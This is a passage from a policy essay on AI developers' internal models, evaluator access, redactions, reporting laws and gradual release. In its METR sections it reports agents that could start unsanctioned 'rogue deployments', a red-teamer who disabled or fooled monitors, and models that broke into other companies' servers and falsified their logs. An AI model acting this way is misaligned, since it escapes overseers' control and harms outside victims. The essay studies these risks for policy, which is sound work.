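How much this matters depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If a few months of careful work is enough, the leading company's staff might finish it before competitors catch up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. Amodei is more optimistic about what developers can achieve, but he too wants a law that would let the government block the training or internal use of a dangerous model. The legislators who would have to pass that law have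 not seen the warning signs available to the developers' staff.

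## What outside evaluators with inside access can tell the public

Lawmakers could learn about a developer's private warning signs from people outside the company who have seen the evidence. Some developers now let outside evaluators read internal data, interview staff and sometimes use unreleased models, and let them publish their conclusions. METR has done much of this work, including the investigation at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack.

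### The terms of access

The developer decides whether to let evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it does so because it wants to be publicly accountable without releasing safety-relevant information that would help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Evaluators can see that information and publish conclusions about the risks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the six team members received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

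A company that cannot veto a report can still remove information from it. For METR's largest assessment, published in November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a report's most alarming material had been removed.

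A company can withhold evidence without redacting anything if it publishes only a summary of that evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it received drafts with and without the redactions, so it could see what Anthropic had taken out (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report, but that report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic did not publish. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether it was appropriate to leave this material out.

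### A month inside four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four.

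METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months.

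Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the company's monitors. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that current models, whose reasoning can be monitored, would find it very hard to evade the monitors, a conclusion that holds only while models write down what they are really planning.

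The pilot examined companies rather than individual models, and its schedule did not depend on releases, so it could cover a model that its developer never meant to sell.

METR disclosed what it gave up to get this access. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but what it published doesn't show which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

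### Has Anthropic doubled its speed?

METR's November assessment of Anthropic went deeper. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

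Since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace, but that argument no longer works with the internal models on the chart.

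Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores could distort the comparison.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On this guess, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, compared with 1.9 times for all factors together. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer.

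In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life". Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

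Most of METR's team concluded, based only partly on benchmarks, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

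### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also read two versions of the 186-page Risk Report for February to July that Anthropic published in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence.

The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors the same day. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators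 implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But no one can measure research speed to within 2%, so "not yet" wrongly implied that the figure was clearly below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and said the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's own safety policy also places a threshold at a factor of two. As Ajeya Cotra describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the test is whether overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its unredacted version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed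 with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met that threshold.

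Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* had welcomed the August report on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst findings. METR could test that assumption, as other outsiders could not, because it could compare the two versions of the report. It could also report a difference in tone without revealing a trade secret. Comparing versions and reporting how they differ may be the most useful thing an evaluator can do when most of the evidence has to stay private.

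### Agreeing with the conclusion, doubting the argument

METR had also criticized Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

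That last piece of evidence existed only because Opus 4.6 was publicly available. An evaluator considering an unreleased model like Model 2 can't point to months of uneventful public use, so inside access doesn't fully replace public release, even for the evaluator.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had said, but mostly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the public version gave a more reassuring picture of monitoring,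 as it had of research speed.

This review was relatively lightweight, and the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Anthropic let harsh criticism through in October but removed research data in November, which suggests it was protecting trade secrets more than its reputation. Trade secrets explain the August wording less well, because competitors would have learned hardly more from "roughly two" than from "not yet by a factor of 2".

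### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. The argument deserves weight from anyone worried about the pace of AI, because if METR had published the training method behind a speedup, rivals could have copied it and sped up AI development further.

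Each evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near misses. A company that could not redact anything might also refuse to let evaluators in, which is why Mowshowitz accepted the redactions while wishing for fewer.

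The case against relying on evaluators' verdicts is that nobody without inside access can check them. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for evaluators to issue verdicts, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and most of companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore recommended that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do.

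Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence. Competing developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, since private exchanges are legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain from speed than employees do. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra considers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack a model because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as Cotra could. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, and METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

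Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreements. But if the evidence is that ambiguous, depending on one small team's reading of it is risky.

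A company could reasonably redact how it sped up its research, since competitors want that information, and still publish how much faster the research became, which is mostly what the public needs to know. Publishing the speedup could also help competitors, who would learn that there is something to look for. Still, the redactions in November covered forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress, the sort of numbers outsiders would use to judge how worried to be.

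### What outsiders can do with a verdict

METR's conclusion was a warning sign for people who follow AI closely. Forecasters changed their predictions, and Cotra called the conclusion the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the Hugging Face attack. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so readers at least knew that the company did not dispute the general picture.

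Cotra also showed how much an outsider can infer from the published number alone. If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that, because part of progress comes from larger amounts of training compute, which AI has not accelerated. Suppose, to simplify Cotra's argument, that half of the earlier progress came from growth in compute and half from better methods. If overall progress is now *r* times as fast, methods must be improving *m* times as fast, where

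0.5 + 0.5*m* = *r*, so *m* = 2*r* − 1.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, finding methods *m* times as fast requires *m*² times as much labor. A doubling of overall progress then implies that AI has multiplied researchers' labor by 9, the top of Cotra's first range of 4 to 9. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 because each new idea is harder to find than the last. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff had guessed in Slack polls.

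But the squaring also magnifies any error in *r*. If AI caused the whole speedup, the formula gives the following results for METR's estimates from benchmark scores.

| METR's estimate | Overall speedup (*r*) | Speedup in methods (*m*) | Implied increase in labor (*m*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
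| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times |

The table ranges from AI as a good assistant at the top to AI that has completely changed research at the bottom. METR settled on a speedup of about two partly because of evidence it could not show, so readers who trust METR will be alarmed, but skeptics can point to 1.4 and change nothing.

A verdict like this also makes a weak focusing event, because it has no victim, no dated incident and no images. A member of Congress could understand the break-in at Hugging Face without knowing what a benchmark was. But somebody has to explain why it matters that a company's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and Anthropic removed the most persuasive parts of that explanation.

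### Late, thinly staffed and by invitation

METR's reports differ a good deal in how quickly they reached the public and in what the companies could remove.

| METR's publication | Period or models covered | Delay before publication | What the company could do | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk report | February 16 to March 16 | About 9 weeks | Redact its own information or withdraw silently | Some details, mostly without a note |
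| Review of the misalignment section | Models as of July 15 | 14 weeks | Veto or redact | Nothing from the review itself |
| Review of the automated research section | Models as of July 15 | 16 weeks | Redact | METR described whatever was important |
| Acceleration assessment | August 12 to October 29 | 1 week | Redact | Most of what METR found most informative |

The public waited 16 weeks to hear that the July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. At the faster pace of 28.8 AECI points a year, Anthropic's best model would have gained about nine points in that time, more than the gap between its internal and public models in December. Evaluators can be much quicker when they are already inside the company. The acceleration assessment came out a week after the work ended, although some of its data were nearly three months old by then.

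METR has few people for this work. Repeating the Anthropic assessment year-round at four companies would take about ten full-time staff, and METR already skips some public models for lack of people. Developers also recruit from the same small pool. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

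METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them for access. It acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. A reader commenting on the four-company report thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That may underrate what the companies gain. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and an independent report has some value to a company seeking public investors. But companies might stop inviting an evaluator whose reports were always unfavorable.

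Evaluators can't make a company fix what they find. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

Companies that never invite an evaluator avoid this scrutiny. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. METR also cannot give a senator the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena that evidence.

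## Laws that require reporting on internal use

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine models it uses only internally, but a law can require the developer to report on them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all apply in some way to models that only their developers use. Most of the reports these laws require go to officials confidentially. California's incident-reporting rule did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident of 2026.

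### What each law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

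The law requires a public report on an individual model only when the company makes that model available to others. These duties also do not apply to a model trained with less computing power than the threshold, however capable it is. More efficient training could therefore produce a dangerous model that the law does not cover. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition.

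New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), so as of December 2026 no company has to report under it yet. Unlike California's law, the New York Legislature's amending bill, *A. 9449*, requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services, renew their registration every two years, and pay the cost of their supervision. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

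The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The limits of the Act's scope remain untested, but Kwon and Casper think it covers most internal deployment because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, but they think a company could not claim this exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial model development.

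Companies that have signed the Code must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. The Code gives them five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | Probably, for most working systems |
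| Regular reporting | Summaries of internal risk assessments, normally quarterly | The same | A general safety framework, with reassessment after material changes |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | The framework. Anonymized yearly totals go to the legislature from 2027 | The framework. Similar yearly totals from 2028 | Little about models that stay internal |

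Both states also require a report within 24 hours if a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. New York's fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

### Three gaps, and what has happened to them

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these laws, one of which was unclear scope. Both states expect a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could run a model for months and still call it testing. New York's regulator can now write rules and could use them to define the word. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, which could also define it (Kuang, 2026,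 *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

Assessments can also go out of date because internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, connecting it to new tools and training it on the company's own code. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it need not report them until the next quarterly summary. At Anthropic's recent pace, its models can improve in a quarter by about as much as the gap between its best internal and public models. The EU Code handles this better because it ties reassessment to changes in computing power, tools or abilities, though the developer still decides whether a change is material.

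Regulators still can't demand records about a model if they don't know it exists. New York's register will list the companies to ask, but not the models they are running. A federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal has the same weakness. It would let the Department of Energy request a model's code, training data and weights, but the department would have no reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company.

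Events have narrowed this gap more than legislation has. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. He knew to investigate because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the attack. That helps with one incident, but officials would still not know to ask about the next one if nobody disclosed it.

Even when a company reports, nobody has to check what it writes. Both states ask for summaries rather than the test results behind them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while empowering officials to verify their claims. But Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the law. The Carnegie report, published in November, listed what California still needed, including a stronger system for evaluating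 models and fuller information about serious incidents.

### A break-in by an internal model

Suppose that in March 2027, a model that a large developer uses only internally breaks into another company's server during ordinary coding work and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt, the damage is small, and the developer's staff discover the break-in the same day.

In California and New York, the developer must report this only if it is a "critical safety incident". Both laws define the term identically, with four categories. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

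If a model used a stolen password and did not try to hide it, the incident probably fits none of the categories. If the model instead falsified its logs to evade the developer's monitoring, the developer might have to report the incident. The table covers both cases, assuming that the developer has signed the EU Code, that the Act covers the model, and that falsifying the logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

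| Time since discovery | Break-in only | Break-in with falsified logs |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | No report due | No report due, unless someone is in imminent physical danger |
| Day 3 | No report due | New York: incident report |
| Day 5 | EU: first report, if the breach is serious | EU: the same |
| Day 15 | No further report due | California: incident report |
| Next quarterly summary | California and New York: included only if it features in a risk assessment | The same |
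| Next yearly report | Not counted | Counted, without the company's name |

The state reports due on days 3 and 15 each need only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and a note of whether internal use was involved. Neither state's AI law requires the developer to tell the company whose server the model broke into.

California has already applied its definition to a real case, the Hugging Face attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had been less certain in July. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that its test was not designed to make them attack a real company. They thought the hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic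 risk.

Snow spoke 16 days before METR reported that agents had falsified some of their own records, so the state may not have had that evidence of deception. Arnold and Llerena identify this as a basic flaw in the law. The definition requires reporting only if a model deceived its developer, which is often clear only after an investigation.

A sudden gain in ability is not a critical safety incident either. If staff found that a model had become able to design a dangerous virus, but nobody had used it to do so, the developer would not have to file an incident report. The state would learn of the discovery only through the developer's next summary of internal risks. The California Legislature wrote that incident reporting should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge, but none of the four categories of critical safety incident covers that.

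The narrow definition matters more than the size of the fines. Suppose that staff notice 60% of break-ins by internal models, that one in ten of those meets the definition, and that companies report every one that does. The state then hears about 6% of all break-ins. Raising the fines would not increase that share, because the companies already obey the law. Widening the definition to cover half of the break-ins that staff notice would increase it to 30%.

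### What a confidential report can and can't do

A confidential report could still be useful, because an official who receives one can question the company, warn a victim or brief the governor. California's Office of Emergency Services has set up a confidential channel for incident reports and quarterly summaries, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The information might not reach many people outside the state agencies that receive it. California exempts both incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use from public records requests, and only staff who need to know may see the summaries. The law lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of internal models are probably the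 best source of information about threats to national security, and states often lack the expertise to deal with those threats. New York's law lets its regulator share the summaries with other parts of government.

Officials who learn of a danger privately may also find it hard to act without public support. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he revived parts of it by executive order, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He might have done the same after a private briefing, but experts' warnings had not persuaded him to sign the bill in 2024. After the attack became public, OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it began supporting only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the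 AI law it once fought* (2026).

Researchers can't check a confidential report. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, academics and employees of rival companies asked how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the models had received and whether OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Arnold and Llerena think these public discussions will greatly improve further investigation of the attack. If OpenAI had reported the attack only confidentially, a few state employees would have had to think of all those questions themselves.

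The yearly reports are too late and too vague to replace the lost public warning signs. If California reviews an incident just after finishing one report, the legislature may not hear of it for almost a year, and then only as part of an anonymous total. Legislators could not learn from a total of two incidents whether a model had tried to steal passwords or sabotage its successor.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

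An employee can still report a danger when the company does not. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for disclosing that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe this. If a fired employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on what they are doing about each complaint.

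These whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who discovers by chance that a model has sabotaged training data may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report legal violations.

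SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the information. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to reporters or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee dismissed for giving METR too much information would therefore struggle to rely on this part of the law, as would someone who posted the same information online.

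The narrow definition of an incident weakens whistleblower protection further. If the law doesn't require a company to report a break-in, an employee can't expose the company's silence as a violation. The employee would have to argue that the break-in revealed a catastrophic danger. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

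Some reformers want to widen the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI asked California to cover models that are still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the break-in in the example, whether or not logs were falsified, but not a model that sabotaged its own developer's research, because no outside company would be involved.

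Arnold and Llerena would instead focus reporting on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That could include an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. A company could send a brief notice, then a full report once it had dealt with the problem. Officials would also have the power to investigate, because they often can't know which details they need until something has happened.

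Regular disclosure would be more likely than incident reporting to reveal a jump in ability, since a jump may not involve any incident. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how their internal models score on tests relevant to AI research and how these models differ from public ones. They also want developers to report how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Test scores would be due after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would see the sensitive details.

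Delaney and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. This timing addresses the problem of fixed quarterly assessments, though someone still has to decide what counts as "substantially" more capable or riskier. The report could generally cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model, which would limit the work. Information about the threat posed by the company's own staff would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

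METR has also argued for regular reporting, partly because a company that must finish its assessment before a release is under pressure to rush it. Regular reports would serve METR's earlier aim of letting the public prepare for new capabilities, if the public could read them.

Dario Amodei's November plan more directly addresses whether companies' reports can be trusted. It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, and place evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator who can read the logs might find the break-in even if the developer never reported it. But the public would learn more only if the law also let evaluators publish, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's work show how much the terms of publication matter.

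The simplest of these proposals, publishing test scores for internal models every 90 days, is probably also the most valuable to the public. Anthropic released detailed results for Mythos Preview while withholding the model, so publication is feasible. Outsiders would learn of a jump in ability within about three months without depending on an accident or a leak, although the scores would not reveal a break-in.

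### Secrets, security and the incentive not to look

Companies worry that disclosure would help their competitors. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run long before release. News that a company had shifted much of its computing power to internal research could also push rivals to do the same. They suggest publishing only normalized figures or general summaries. Where that isn't possible, or could worsen the race between companies, companies would give the figures to regulators in confidence or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

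Reputation is a harder problem, because a company may object to disclosure when the truth would make it look bad. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't fully remove this concern, but argue that companies still benefit from learning about a problem before it becomes a serious incident. That is true if the company wants to fix the problem, but one that wants to keep using a risky model may see no benefit.

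Security is a better reason for keeping some details confidential. A description of a company's monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it, and a state office that held many such descriptions would attract spies. The California Legislature exempted the reports from public records laws partly because publication could compromise the response to an incident. That risk justifies a delay while the company fixes a weakness, but it is a poor reason to hide a break-in permanently, since an attacker would learn very little just from knowing that it took place.

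Some officials also worry about receiving too many reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A small agency that received thousands of trivial reports could miss the important one. Keeping notices short and grouping reports of minor incidents would reduce that risk.

The most troubling objection to reporting laws is that they can discourage companies from looking for problems. California requires quarterly reports on "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The company must publish a framework describing how it assesses those risks and must follow it, but it writes the framework itself. The incident deadlines have a similar effect, because a company that never examines its logs may never trigger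 them. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers a critical safety incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

A company like Anthropic, which searched its past test runs and found break-ins that two of the victims hadn't noticed, could look more dangerous than a rival that never searched. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by doing poor assessments. They would also let companies report anonymously and in groups, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. Anonymity would encourage companies to search, but the public wouldn't learn which company had the problem. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring avoids that trade-off, because a company that failed to look would be breaking the law.

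## Gradual public release as a way for society to adapt

Public release lets people use a model themselves, whereas reporting laws give officials a description of it. Supporters of gradual release want developers to release a series of models, each only somewhat better than the last, so that people can learn from one before the next arrives. If a developer instead keeps its models internal for a year and then releases the best one, everyone else has to adjust to a year of progress at once.

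### Why the size of a step matters

Suppose that a new model lets anyone find 1,200 serious flaws in common software, and that the people who maintain the software can fix 400 a month. The repairs take three months, with an average of 600 flaws open during that time, so attackers get 1,800 flaw-months of opportunity. Now suppose the same ability arrives in four steps, three months apart, each exposing 300 flaws. The maintainers fix each batch in about three weeks, and the total falls to 450 flaw-months. In general, *F* flaws that arrive together give attackers

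*F*²/(2*r*)

flaw-months, where *r* is the number fixed per month. The *F* is squared because a larger batch contains more flaws and also takes longer to clear. Splitting it into *n* equal steps divides the total by *n*, as long as the maintainers finish each batch before the next one arrives. If the four steps came two weeks apart, the backlog would grow with every release. Faster AI progress therefore makes gradual release less useful, even if each step stays small.

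Some dangers can't be split into small steps this way. At some point a model becomes good enough to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and reaching that point in small steps does not make the last step harmless. People could at least get a warning from earlier models that can nearly do this.

When progress speeds up, developers also have to release models more often to keep the improvement between releases small. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, expects AI to improve smoothly inside companies but in jumps outside them, because releases may not become more frequent as research accelerates. At Anthropic's recent pace, a company that used to release a model every three months would now need to release one about every seven weeks.

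Frequent releases leave less time to test each model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were already getting far less time with models before release. They also faced rising computing costs and models whose abilities were harder to measure. A developer could keep the steps between releases small by releasing models that nobody had properly examined.

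### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI tried gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It had trained four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and feared that people would use the bigger ones to write fake news or impersonate others by email. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company released the smallest version in February, the next in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Each was roughly two to three times the size of the one before. OpenAI hoped the nine months would give researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to become a little more skeptical of what it read.

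Cornell University used the time to study how easily AI-written disinformation fools people, and the University of Texas studied how to detect it. In May, OpenAI published sample text from all four versions so that others could train detectors, even for the versions they could not yet use.

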